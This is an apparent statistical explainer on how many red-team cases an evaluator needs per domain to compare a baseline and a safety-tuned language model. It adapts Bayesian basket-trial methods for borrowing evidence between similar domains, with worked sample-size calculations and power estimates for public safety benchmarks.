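# Sizing safety evaluations across many domains by sharing evidence between similar ones

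## Comparing two models domain by domain, and the idea taken from basket trials

Developers of AI language models check their safety partly by red-teaming, in which people or other models write requests meant to draw out a harmful response, and a grader marks each response safe or unsafe. Each request or task given to a model and graded is a red-team case, and a model's unsafe rate is the share of cases on which it responds unsafely. Developers also train models specifically to lower this rate, which is called safety tuning. To test whether the tuning worked, they usually compare the unsafe rate of the model before tuning (the baseline) with that of the tuned model.

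An evaluator often needs more than one result from that test. The same model may handle questions about weapons, fraud and self-harm, in dozens of languages, with or without tools such as a web browser. A domain is one harm category, language or tool setting, or one combination of these, for which the evaluator wants a separate verdict. The evaluator then has to decide how many cases each domain needs. *Bayesian sample size determination in basket trials borrowing information between subsets* (Zheng, Grayling and colleagues, 2022) solves a closely related problem in medicine, where one trial tests a drug in several groups of patients. Its method shares evidence between groups that the planners judge similar, so each group needs fewer patients. An evaluator can try the same approach with AI models, but the reduction in cases depends on a judgment of similarity that may be wrong.

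### Why one average is not enough

Single safety scores are in demand. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines five evaluations into one number, partly to help users choose between models. But an average can stay flat while the scores in individual domains move in opposite directions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on models released in August, lists the share of responses that were not unsafe in eight categories of disallowed content for several model versions. Between the May and June updates of GPT-5.5 Instant, the plain average of the eight scores stayed at 0.942, while the self-harm score rose from 0.875 to 0.937 and the score for sexual content involving minors fell from 0.991 to 0.939, so the unsafe rate there rose from 0.9% to 6.1%. The table gives no case counts, so it is hard to say how much of either change is noise. The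 spread is wider across models. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average safety score of 73.2% over ten domains, with individual scores from 8.7% to 100%.

The obvious remedy is to test every domain fully, but the number of graded responses required grows quickly. A baseline model might respond unsafely on 1% of cases and a tuned model on 0.5%. Rates of this order are realistic. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists a 1.4% failure rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra against attempts to get help with chemical weapons. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. For ten domains and two models, that comes to 73,580 graded responses.

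Public test sets are far smaller. HarmBench, one of the best known, has 400 harmful queries, and Kaur estimates that it has an 18.7% chance of detecting the same drop, even with all categories pooled. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated graders, used a random 100 of those queries, because spreading the labelling over all 400 would have left too few samples for each combination of attack, model and category. One category in OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* has only 30 prompts. If two models have true unsafe rates of 1% and 0.5%, there is a 64% chance that neither gives an unsafe response in 30 independent cases, and the evaluator would then learn almost nothing about which is safer.

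### Measuring the effect of tuning

Statisticians often compare small rates through odds. The odds of an unsafe response are the probability of an unsafe response divided by the probability of a safe one. For the baseline that is 0.01/0.99, or 0.0101, and for the tuned model 0.005/0.995, or 0.0050. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio, and its natural logarithm is the log-odds ratio:

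$$\theta = \ln\frac{0.01/0.99}{0.005/0.995} = \ln 2.01 = 0.698$$

This number is the safety effect of tuning in the domain. A positive value means the tuned model is safer, zero means no difference, and a negative value means tuning made the model less safe. In the OpenAI figures above, the change from May to June is +0.75 for self-harm and −1.97 for sexual content involving minors.

Two domains can have very different unsafe rates and still have the same safety effect, measured as a log-odds ratio. A drop from 1% to 0.5% gives a log-odds ratio of 0.698, and a drop from 10% to 5.2% gives nearly the same value. An evaluator who shares evidence about the effect therefore has to assume only that tuning changed the odds by a similar factor in each domain, not that the domains have the same unsafe rate.

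The evaluator has to estimate the true rates from counts. Suppose each model answers 1,000 cases in one domain, and the baseline gives 10 unsafe responses and the tuned model 5. The estimated effect is 0.698, but it is based on only fifteen unsafe responses, and another 1,000 cases per model could easily give a different estimate. The variance, which measures how much the estimate would scatter over repeated evaluations, is about 0.30. Precision is one divided by the variance, here 3.3. Doubling the cases doubles the precision, and the precisions of independent estimates of the same effect add up, so precision is a convenient unit for measuring how much evidence one domain gets from another.

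The method of Zheng and colleagues is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about the safety effect before seeing the results, and combines it with the results to get an updated distribution, the posterior. With a prior centred on zero and wide enough to have almost no influence (a variance of 100, as in the 2022 paper), the ten-against-five result gives a posterior probability of about 0.90 that the tuned model is safer. If the evaluator requires 0.95 to declare an improvement, 1,000 cases per model are too few. The evaluator can also use results from other domains to set the prior, which is called borrowing. If results from similar domains justify a narrower prior centred on a positive effect, the same fifteen unsafe responses may be enough.

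### Basket trials and three ways to analyse them

A basket trial tests one treatment in several subgroups of patients under a single protocol. Typically the patients have different cancers that share a feature the drug acts on, such as a mutation. Some of these cancers are rare, so some subgroups are small, and the statisticians have to decide how much results from one subgroup should count in another. *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials* (Zhou and Ji, 2024) describes trials in which statisticians made this decision in three different ways.

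In the trial of vemurafenib, a drug for cancers with a particular mutation in the BRAF gene, investigators planned each subgroup separately. Among 84 patients, they saw signs that the drug was active in lung cancer and in one group of rare blood-related disorders, but not in every subgroup. Separate analysis let them see these differences. Small subgroups were a problem, as they usually are, and the breast cancer, ovarian cancer and myeloma cohorts recruited so few patients that the investigators moved them into a mixed "all others" cohort.

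The larotrectinib trial instead pooled all 55 of its patients, who had 12 types of cancer. 75% of the patients responded, and regulators approved the drug for any tumour with the relevant gene fusion. Zhou and Ji treat this as a special case, because the fusion drives the cancer wherever in the body it occurs. Without such a strong biological reason, pooling could make a treatment look effective for a subgroup it doesn't help, because the other subgroups responded.

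The statisticians for a trial of imatinib in 179 patients with ten subtypes of sarcoma chose partial sharing. They used a hierarchical model, which treats the subgroups' effects as draws from one common distribution and pulls each estimate towards the overall average. This makes the estimates more precise, but Zhou and Ji explain that too little sharing wastes the benefit, too much raises the rate of false positives, and a trial with few subgroups contains little information about the right amount.

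The running example shows how large these risks can be. Suppose each model is tested on 1,000 cases in each of ten domains. Tuning lowers the unsafe rate from 1% to 0.5% in nine domains and has no effect in the tenth, and every observed count equals its expected value.

- Analysed separately, each of the nine improved domains reaches a posterior probability of about 0.90. None clears the 0.95 bar, although tuning worked in all nine.
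- Pooled, the baseline has 100 unsafe responses in 10,000 cases and the tuned model has 55. The posterior probability of improvement is above 0.999, and an evaluator who applies this to every domain declares the tenth improved as well.

The mistake in the tenth domain is a false improvement verdict. Partial sharing can help the other nine domains reach the threshold with less risk of this mistake, provided that the evaluator limits how much the tenth borrows. If the evaluator wrongly treats the tenth domain as similar to the rest, the other nine domains' results raise its estimate too. This is false borrowing, the sharing of evidence between domains whose safety effects differ. Better statistics cannot remove the trade-off entirely. Sauer, Ritz and Kieser (2026), in *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials*, give a mathematical counterexample showing that no single test is the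 most powerful in every scenario. A design that performs well when all subgroups respond alike loses some of that performance when they respond differently.

Zheng and colleagues also share evidence partially, and their design has two features that suit a safety evaluation. It randomises patients in each subgroup between the treatment and a control, which most basket trials lack, and this matches the comparison between a tuned model and its baseline. The planners also state in advance how similar each pair of subgroups is, building on a model from *Borrowing of information across patient subgroups in a basket trial* (2019), and then calculate all the subgroup sizes together. The reduction in sample size varies widely. In one simulated trial with seven subgroups, treating them all as perfectly alike cut the total from about 325 patients to 62. In another, where the assumed similarity was low,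 the total fell only from 178 to 168.

### From patients to cases

Most of the parts of a basket trial have a direct counterpart in a safety evaluation.

| Basket trial | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| Patient | Case |
| Treatment | Safety tuning |
| Control | Baseline model |
| Patient subgroup | Domain |
| Treatment effect in a subgroup | Safety effect in a domain |

Comparing two models differs from a basket trial in some ways, one of which helps the evaluator. A patient in a randomised basket trial gets either the treatment or the control, but both models can answer the same cases, so neither gets harder cases by chance. How much this helps depends on whether the two models fail on the same cases. If the tuned model fails only on cases that the baseline also fails, the variance of the difference between the two failure rates falls to about a third of what separate sets of cases would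 give. If the failures are unrelated, there is no gain. The formulas of Zheng and colleagues assume separate groups of patients, so on this count they will tend to give a larger number of cases than a paired evaluation needs.

Safety evaluations also have a disadvantage compared with trials, because evaluators write their cases, while a trial recruits people who actually have the disease. Trial patients are not a perfect random sample, but they come from a population that exists independently of the trial. An unsafe rate of 1% is always 1% of a particular collection of prompts. OpenAI says it built its own test sets around cases that existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not represent average traffic. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries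 came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks. Prompts written from shared templates also tend to succeed or fail together, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 unrelated ones. Selection can also bias the comparison between models. If an evaluator collects cases on which the baseline failed, another model with different weak spots will look safer on them even if it is no safer overall.

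Running a model several times on the same prompt helps show how unreliable that prompt is, since the model may refuse the first time and give a harmful answer the fifth. But reruns reveal little about the rest of the domain, so they should not be counted as additional cases. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failure in three runs, while a small minority accounted for most of the failures. Reruns can still matter for rankings. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that repeated sampling changed how models compared. Kaur discusses an Anthropic disclosure in which the model answered 328 prompts five times each, giving 1,640 responses. If responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5 (a value picked here for illustration),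 the standard correction would make those 1,640 responses worth about 547 independent ones.

Investigators in a basket trial cannot create more patients with a rare cancer, but an evaluator can usually write more cases and so has less reason to borrow. When cases are cheap to write and grade, it is better to test each domain with enough cases of its own, because this avoids the risk of false borrowing. Borrowing is easier to justify when each case is expensive, for example when a biologist has to grade the response or an agent has to work for hours on one task.

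Using this method to size safety evaluations is still only a proposal, and as of early December 2026 there appears to be no published safety evaluation that set its case numbers this way. The most similar studies share evidence for other purposes. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a hierarchical model that pools information across test items to decide when an evaluation already under way can end. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial comparing novices who had AI help with novices who had only the internet, used partial pooling across five laboratory tasks to analyse its results. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) moves repeat runs towards the prompts where they are most informative. This saved over 40% of the runs on some benchmarks but gained little on JailbreakBench, where models refused nearly every prompt.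 Even in medicine, the method is much less developed in practice than in theory, and Sauer and colleagues cite a recent review that found only 12 trials using this kind of adaptive borrowing between their arms.

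## How many cases one domain needs on its own

To judge how many cases borrowing evidence saves, an evaluator first has to know how many a domain needs without it. In the running example, where the baseline is unsafe on 1% of cases and the tuned model on 0.5%, the domain needs about 3,830 cases for each model. This number depends on the rule for declaring an improvement, the size of improvement the evaluator wants to detect, and the unsafe rates. It also assumes that the two models answer separate sets of unrelated cases. Giving both models the same cases can cut the number to about a third, while near-duplicate prompts can multiply it several times.

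### Two verdicts and the gap between them

The decision rule that Zheng and colleagues use comes from Whitehead, Valdés-Márquez and colleagues (2008), who set it out in *Bayesian sample size for exploratory clinical trials incorporating historical data*. They wanted a trial to be large enough to give convincing evidence one way or the other. Applied to a safety evaluation, the rule asks the evaluator to choose a target effect δ, the smallest improvement worth detecting, and allows two verdicts:

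- The tuned model is safer, if the posterior probability that the safety effect θ is above 0 is at least 0.95.
- The tuned model is not better by the target, if the posterior probability that θ is at most δ is at least 0.80.

In the running example the target is 0.698, which means roughly halving the odds of an unsafe response.

The posterior is approximately normal, with mean d and standard deviation σ. The evaluator can declare the tuned model safer if d is at least 1.645σ, because at least 95% of the probability is then above 0. The evaluator can declare it not better by the target if d is at most δ − 0.842σ, because at least 80% of the probability is then below δ. When σ is large, there is a gap between these cut-offs where neither verdict is possible. With 1,000 cases per model and ten unsafe responses against five, σ is 0.55 and the gap runs from 0.24 to 0.90. The actual estimate, 0.698,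 is well inside it.

More cases make σ smaller, and the gap closes when 1.645σ is no larger than δ − 0.842σ. Rearranged, the condition is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} \ge \left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The left side is the posterior precision. For a target of 0.698, the right side is 12.7, almost four times the 3.3 that 1,000 cases per model provide. At a precision of 12.7, the two cut-offs meet at an estimated effect of 0.46, so a verdict of "safer" requires the tuned model's odds of an unsafe response to be lower by a factor of about 1.6.

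The verdict can be "not better by the target" even when tuning very probably helped. Suppose each model answers 3,828 cases and the baseline gives 38 unsafe responses. If the tuned model gives 25, the probability that it is safer is 0.949, just short of the threshold, and the probability that the effect is at most the target is 0.86, which leads to this verdict. With 24 unsafe responses, both conditions hold, because the observed counts make the posterior slightly narrower than the plan assumed. The evaluator should therefore decide beforehand which verdict takes precedence. Whitehead, Wason and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian sample size determination using robust commensurate priors with interpretable discrepancy weights*, check for efficacy first and consider futility only if that fails.

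Zheng and colleagues chose 0.95 and 0.80 because, without borrowing, these thresholds lead to about the same sample sizes as a conventional test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the target effect. In the running example, too, the evaluator wrongly declares the model safer about 5% of the time if tuning has no effect, and detects the improvement about 80% of the time if tuning achieves the target. But a posterior probability is not an error rate, as the 2026 paper stresses, and the two can differ greatly when the prior is informative. In one of the paper's simulated set-ups, where historical trials strongly favoured the treatment, the treatment was declared effective in 79.8% of new trials even though it had no effect.

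The thresholds are also a choice, and high ones require many more cases. Lowering 0.95 to 0.90 in the running example would reduce the number of cases needed per model from about 3,830 to about 2,790.

### From precision to cases

For outcomes with two possible values, such as safe and unsafe, Zheng and colleagues give a separate formula in their supplement. Without borrowing it becomes

$$n \ge \left[\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\delta}\right)^2-\frac{1}{s_0^2}\right]\left(\frac{1}{r_B(1-r_B)}+\frac{1}{r_T(1-r_T)}\right)$$

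where r_B and r_T are the unsafe rates of the baseline and the tuned model, and s₀² is the variance of the prior. With a prior variance of 100, the prior contributes a precision of only 0.01. The bracket on the right is 101 for the baseline plus 201 for the tuned model, or 302 in total. Multiplying 12.67 by 302 gives 3,828 cases.

In the main paper's formula for continuous outcomes, n is the total number of patients in both groups. The supplement also describes n as the total, but its variance formula is for n patients in each group. An evaluator who split 3,828 cases between two models, instead of giving each model 3,828, would get half the required precision, and the chance of detecting the target effect would fall from 80% to about 55%.

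The same formula gives very different answers for other rates:

| Baseline rate | Tuned rate | Target effect | Required precision | Cases per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.811 | 9.4 | about 160 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.698 | 12.7 | about 3,830 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.694 | 12.8 | about 38,500 |
| 1% | 0.75% | 0.290 | 73.4 | about 17,300 |

In each of the top three rows, tuning halves the unsafe rate and the evaluator can expect about 50 to 60 unsafe responses from the two models together. Nearly all the information about the safety effect comes from unsafe responses, so the number of cases needed depends mostly on how many it takes to collect enough of them. Collecting the same number takes ten times as many cases at a rate of 0.1% as at 1%. Halving the drop from 0.5 to 0.25 percentage points, as in the bottom row, multiplies the number of cases needed by four and a half.

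In practice, the evaluator has to guess the rates before running the evaluation. If the true rates are half the assumed rates, 3,830 cases produce only half the expected unsafe responses, and the chance of detecting a halving again falls to about 55%. In a small test, the tuned model may give no unsafe responses, which leaves the log-odds ratio undefined. At a rate of 0.5%, this happens in about one in five tests with 300 cases. Statisticians usually add half a response to each count to avoid this, but the result then depends heavily on the adjustment.

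The calculation also assumes that the evaluator fixes the number of cases in advance, instead of stopping when the result looks good, and that every label is correct. Arawjo (2026) found in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that statistical tests on AI graders' raw scores produce too many false positives.

### What existing test suites can detect

The figure of 3,679 prompts per model from Kaur comes from a conventional test on the difference between the two rates, and it is only about 4% below the Bayesian figure. Kaur used the same test to check eight public evaluation suites. For each one, Kaur took the number of prompts, assumed unsafe rates for the two models, and simulated 8,000 evaluations by drawing a random number of unsafe responses for each model. The share of simulations in which a one-sided test at the 5% level detected a 50% reduction is the suite's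 power. The paper's text gives these results for a baseline rate of 1%:

| Suite | Prompts | Chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench, Chinese subset | 2,100 | 59.3% |

The other four suites fall between XSTest and SafetyBench, so none reaches 80%. These calculations are only about size and do not rank the suites by quality. Two of the suites do not test for harmful responses in the usual sense. The 250 XSTest prompts are harmless requests that a model should not refuse, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Detecting a halving takes fewer cases when failures are common. At a baseline rate of 8%, it takes about 430 cases per model, and half of the suites have enough prompts.

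Kaur separates this task from bounding one model's unsafe rate, which can take far fewer cases. A model with a true unsafe rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of giving no unsafe responses in 299 unrelated cases. A run of 299 cases with no unsafe responses is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many cases.

Setting 299 cases against 3,679 somewhat understates how many cases bounding needs, because 299 are enough only if the model has no failures. A tuned model with a true failure rate of 0.5% has just a 22% chance of that. An evaluator who allows a few failures and wants an 80% chance of showing that such a model is below 1% needs about 2,000 cases. That is still a little over half the number per model for a comparison, and only one model has to be tested. A comparison is harder because the baseline's rate is also uncertain.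 If earlier testing on the same kind of prompts has already established the baseline's rate accurately, bounding the tuned model's rate may answer the question well enough.

### Giving both models the same cases

When both models answer the same cases, the evaluator can look at the difference between them case by case. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, sets out the standard sample-size formula for this design. With the one-sided thresholds of the running example, it is

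$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,\sigma_D^2}{(r_B-r_T)^2}$$

$$\sigma_D^2 = r_B(1-r_B)+r_T(1-r_T)-2\rho\sqrt{r_B(1-r_B)\,r_T(1-r_T)}$$

Here σ_D² is the variance of the difference on a single case, and ρ is the correlation between the two models' failures. If the models tend to fail on the same cases, ρ is positive and the variance falls. ρ cannot reach 1 when the models' failure rates differ. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, its maximum is 0.71, which occurs when the tuned model fails only on cases where the baseline also fails.

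| Tuned model's failures that the baseline shares | Variance of the difference | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Only as many as chance would produce | 0.0149 | about 3,680 |
| Half | 0.0100 | about 2,470 |
| All | 0.0050 | about 1,230 |

In the bottom row, the baseline shares all of the tuned model's failures, so those cases cancel out. The two models then differ only on the 0.5% of cases where the baseline alone fails, which gives a variance of 0.005 × 0.995. In the top row, pairing brings no statistical gain, but the evaluator still writes only 3,680 cases in total instead of a separate 3,680 for each model.

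The figure of 1,230 cases is slightly too low. The formula uses a normal approximation, which is rough for small counts, and the evaluator can expect only about six cases on which the baseline alone fails. An exact test would need about 1,340 cases. Kotawala checked the approximation on simulated tests with 500 items and accuracies from 50% to 90%, so those checks provide little evidence about how well it works at failure rates near 1%.

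These calculations use the difference between the two rates, but the saving is almost the same for the log-odds ratio. If the baseline fails every case that the tuned model fails, the factor of 302 in Zheng and colleagues' formula falls to 101, and the number of cases needed falls from about 3,830 to about 1,280.

The overlap between two real models has to be measured. Kotawala made 40 comparisons between five open models of similar size on four public benchmarks, and found that pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the variance of the paired difference is about the same as the variance of one model's score alone, a rule of thumb that holds for many evaluations. For the baseline in the running example, this rule gives about 2,450 cases, close to the middle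 row of the table.

Both findings come mainly from tests of ability, such as coding and mathematics, so they are only a rough guide for refusals. A tuned model and its baseline share most of their training, so their failures might overlap more than those of two unrelated models. But safety tuning deliberately changes the responses under test and could introduce failures that the baseline didn't have. A pilot run on a few hundred shared cases would give a rough idea of the overlap, although at a 1% failure rate it would contain only a handful of failures. The evaluator can also plan without counting on any gain from overlap. Pairing needs no assumption about other domains, so it makes sense to use it before considering borrowing evidence from them.

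### Near-duplicate prompts

All of these numbers assume that cases are independent, but prompts in a family written from one template are not. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the number of cases needed by the design effect, 1 + (g − 1)ρ, where g is the average family size and ρ is now the correlation between responses within a family. In Kaur's two examples, the correlation is only 0.1, but the design effect is 1.9 for families of ten prompts and 3.4 for families of 25. In the running example, this raises the number of cases needed per model from 3,830 to about 7,300 and 13,000, respectively.

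In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) looked for such families in existing test sets. They converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured whether the prompts bunched together more than random points would. On their scale, 0.5 means no bunching and values near 1 mean strong bunching. The three parts of HarmBench scored between 0.61 and 0.66, and four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool that scans models for vulnerabilities, scored between 0.73 and 0.88.

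They then ran the four Garak sets 25 times on each of two small language models, grouped similar prompts together and estimated one attack success rate per group. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. In one set, which tries to make a model output control codes for a computer terminal, the ordinary average attack success rate was 31% for one model and 21% for the other. After the correction, the rates were 26% and 24%, which reduced the difference from 10 percentage points to 2.

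If the same factors applied to the running example, the evaluator would need between about 5,000 and 21,400 cases per model. The upper end is probably too high for a varied domain. The Garak sets contain only 36 to 64 prompts each, all built around one type of attack, and the method counts each group of similar prompts as one sample, whatever its size. HarmBench showed much weaker bunching. The correction also changes what the evaluator measures, because it gives a group of two prompts the same weight as a group of twenty. This is sensible if the larger group is an accident of how someone wrote the test, but less so if those attacks are in fact more common.

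When comparing two models, the relevant correlation is that of the difference between them. Kotawala measured it on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with 14 subjects, and found a median of 0.001. With about 859 questions per subject, even this gave a design effect of 1.88. For one pair of models, whose gap came mostly from particular subjects, the required number of questions rose from 432 to 13,621. An evaluator who pools several harm categories into one domain could have the same problem if tuning works in some categories but not others.

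Evaluators often seem to underestimate their uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, the evaluation needs four times as many cases to reach the precision it appears to have. When the paper resamples its data to estimate uncertainty, it keeps all reworded versions of a question together, and an evaluator can do the same with families of red-team prompts.

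### Running the same case again

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single run misclassifies 7.6% of prompts because responses vary from run to run. It recommends at least three runs per prompt for a reliable benchmark and ten or more for deployment decisions. But a single run of each prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the unsafe rate for a whole domain.

Wang's analysis shows how much extra runs can add to the precision of that estimate. The variance of a score has one part that comes from the choice of cases and another from the randomness of the model's responses. With n independent cases and m runs of each, the variance of the average is

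$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{cases}}+\frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{m}\right)$$

Extra runs shrink only the second part of the variance, while extra cases shrink both. For a fixed number of responses, the variance is therefore lowest when the evaluator runs as many different cases as possible, once each.

If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, repeated runs of one case can never provide more information than two independent cases run once each. To match the precision of 3,830 cases run once each, the evaluator would need about 2,300 cases run five times each, or 11,500 responses per model. Repeating runs is worthwhile only if writing a new case costs much more than running and grading an existing one.

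Reruns can be more valuable when both models answer the same cases. The noise from the choice of cases then depends on how much the difference between the models varies from case to case, which may be small even if some cases are much harder than others. Wang found that in paired comparisons the randomness of responses usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the standard error of the difference between two typical models was about 6 percentage points with separate questions, 4 with paired questions, and 1 to 2 with paired questions averaged over many runs.

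Safety tests may benefit less, because a small minority of prompts can produce most of the failures, as in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*. If tuning prevents failures on some of those prompts but not others, the difference between the models varies a lot from case to case, and only new cases will reduce that part of the noise.

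## How one domain borrows evidence from another

Suppose the earlier result, 10 unsafe responses from the baseline and 5 from the tuned model in 1,000 cases each, comes from a fraud domain. That result alone gives a probability of about 0.90 that the tuned model is safer, below the 0.95 threshold. The evaluator also has results from phishing and weapons. In phishing, the baseline gave 20 unsafe responses and the tuned model gave 10, in 2,000 cases each. In weapons, each model gave 10 unsafe responses in 1,000 cases. Zheng and colleagues' statistical model turns the phishing and weapons results into a prior for the safety effect in fraud.

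The main component of that model, the commensurate prior, comes from work on reusing old trial data. Hobbs, Carlin and colleagues wanted a new trial to use earlier trials' results only to the extent that they agreed with its own (*Hierarchical Commensurate and Power Prior Models for Adaptive Incorporation of Historical Information*, 2011). Hobbs, Sargent and Carlin modified the method and presented it as an extension of a 1976 proposal by the statistician Stuart Pocock (*Commensurate Priors for Incorporating Historical Information in Clinical Trials*, 2012). Zheng and Wason then replaced the earlier trials with the other subgroups of the same trial, so that every subgroup both lends and borrows evidence (*Borrowing of information across patient subgroups in a basket trial*).

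### A prior from one other domain

The model treats the effect in phishing, θ_q, as a biased copy of the effect in fraud, θ_k. The evaluator doesn't know the size or direction of the bias, and so assumes that it is zero on average and has some precision ν:

$$\theta_k \mid \theta_q, \nu \sim N(\theta_q,\ 1/\nu)$$

This is the commensurate prior. We can learn a lot about fraud from the phishing results if ν is large, because the two effects are then probably close, but almost nothing if ν is near zero.

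The evaluator doesn't know ν either, so it gets a prior of its own. Zheng and colleagues use a mixture of two Gamma distributions, which are distributions over positive numbers:

$$\nu \sim w\,\text{Gamma}(a_1,b_1)+(1-w)\,\text{Gamma}(a_2,b_2)$$

In the 2022 paper, the low-precision distribution is Gamma(1.1, 1.1), with a mean precision of 1, and the high-precision distribution is Gamma(54, 3), with a mean of 18. The discrepancy weight w is the prior probability that the low-precision distribution applies. The evaluator sets w for each pair of domains before seeing the results, with 0 for domains that should behave alike and 1 for unrelated ones.

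Averaging over all possible values of ν gives a mixture of two t distributions, which is awkward to use in a sample-size formula. Zheng, Jaki and Wason (2023), in *Bayesian sample size determination using commensurate priors to leverage preexperimental data*, replaced it with the normal distribution that has the same mean and variance:

$$\theta_k \mid \theta_q \approx N\left(\theta_q,\ \frac{w\,b_1}{a_1-1}+\frac{(1-w)\,b_2}{a_2-1}\right)$$

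With the 2022 values, the added variance rises linearly with the weight w, from the second fraction, 3/53 = 0.057, when w is 0 to the first, 1.1/0.1 = 11, when w is 1.

These variances are on the log-odds scale and are easier to judge as ratios, so the third column below shows the largest factor by which the odds ratios in the two domains could differ, with 95% probability. The last column converts the maximum borrowed precision into cases at the unsafe rates of the running example, where a precision of 1 requires 302 cases per model.

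| w | Added variance | Odds ratios differ by a factor of up to | Most that one other domain can be worth, in cases per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.057 | 1.6 | about 5,340 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 4.6 | about 500 |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 8.2 | about 260 |
| 0.3 | 3.34 | 36 | about 90 |
| 1 | 11 | 665 | about 27 |

Setting w to 0 is a strong assumption. If tuning is known to halve the odds of an unsafe response in phishing, the evaluator is then 95% sure that it divides the odds in fraud by between 1.3 and 3.2. The prior probability that tuning fails to reduce the odds in fraud is only about 0.2%. With w = 1, a factor of 665 covers any effect an evaluator is likely to see, so the evaluator borrows almost nothing.

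Moving w from 0 to 0.1 cuts the most that another domain can be worth by 95%, although a weight of 0.1 seems like mild doubt. This is largely because of the normal approximation. With w = 0.1, the two odds ratios have an 89% probability of being within a factor of 1.6 of each other in the original mixture, but only a 34% probability in the normal distribution that replaces it. The small chance of a huge gap inflates the variance, and a normal distribution with that variance makes moderate gaps more likely too.

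The added variance of 11 also depends heavily on the exact Gamma parameters. Gamma(1.2, 1.2) has the same mean as Gamma(1.1, 1.1) and looks very similar, but its added variance is 6, because the formula divides by a₁ − 1. Zheng and colleagues illustrated their values with a trial that measured cognition on a scale from −5 to 5 and had a target effect of 2.3. In that trial, the standard deviation at w = 0 was about a tenth of the target effect, compared with a third in the running example.

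Zheng, Jaki and Wason used Gamma(2, 2) and Gamma(18, 3) for a trial that did measure its effect as a log-odds ratio. Under these priors, "alike" means within a factor of 2.3 and "unrelated" within a factor of 16. The most that another domain can be worth then rises from 260 to about 840 cases per model at w = 0.1, and falls from 5,340 to about 1,710 at w = 0. They found that changing Gamma(18, 3) to Gamma(54, 3) made little difference to the sample sizes in their examples, but those examples had little earlier data, and its sampling error mattered more. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) tested five priors for this kind of precision, some of which favour much stronger borrowing than others.

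The final formula uses only the two variances, so an evaluator could skip the Gamma distributions and choose the variances directly. To do this, the evaluator would decide how many times larger one odds ratio can be than another while the two still count as alike.

So far the calculation assumes that the effect in phishing is known exactly. In fact it comes from 30 unsafe responses, so its own sampling variance has to go in as well:

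$$\xi_{qk}^2 = s_q^2+v_{qk}$$

Here v_qk is the variance added by the pair's discrepancy weight w, and s_q² is the variance of the effect estimated from domain q alone, with a wide prior. For phishing, s_q² is 0.151. If the evaluator considers phishing and fraud alike and sets w to 0, the total is 0.207. For weapons, the sampling variance is 0.202. With w = 0.3, the total is 3.54, and nearly all of it comes from the assumed gap between the domains.

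Zheng, Jaki and Wason point out that the log-odds ratio is approximately normal only if the underlying rates are not close to 0 or 1. In safety evaluations, they often are. A large number of cases can compensate, because the approximation improves as unsafe responses accumulate, but it is still rough with only five unsafe responses from the tuned model.

### Combining several domains

The evaluator now has one prior for fraud based on phishing and another based on weapons. To merge them, Zheng and colleagues give each a synthesis weight p, which depends on the discrepancy weights:

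$$p_{qk}=\frac{u_{qk}}{\sum_j u_{jk}},\qquad u_{qk}=e^{-w_{qk}^2/c_0}$$

The sum runs over all the other domains, so the weights for each borrowing domain add up to 1. The constant c₀ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the most similar domain. At the paper's value of 0.05, phishing gets 0.86 and weapons 0.14. With c₀ = 1 the split would be nearly even, and with c₀ = 0.01 phishing would get nearly all the weight. Zheng and Wason's original version used the discrepancy itself in the exponent instead of its square. Squaring makes the weights less sensitive to small discrepancies.

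The combined prior is

$$\theta_k \mid \text{other domains} \sim N\left(\sum_q p_{qk}\lambda_q,\ \sum_q p_{qk}^2\,\xi_{qk}^2\right)$$

where λ_q is the estimated effect in domain q. For fraud, the mean is 0.60 and the variance 0.224, which is a precision of 4.5. The variance formula treats the errors of the separate priors as independent, an assumption that causes trouble when there are many domains.

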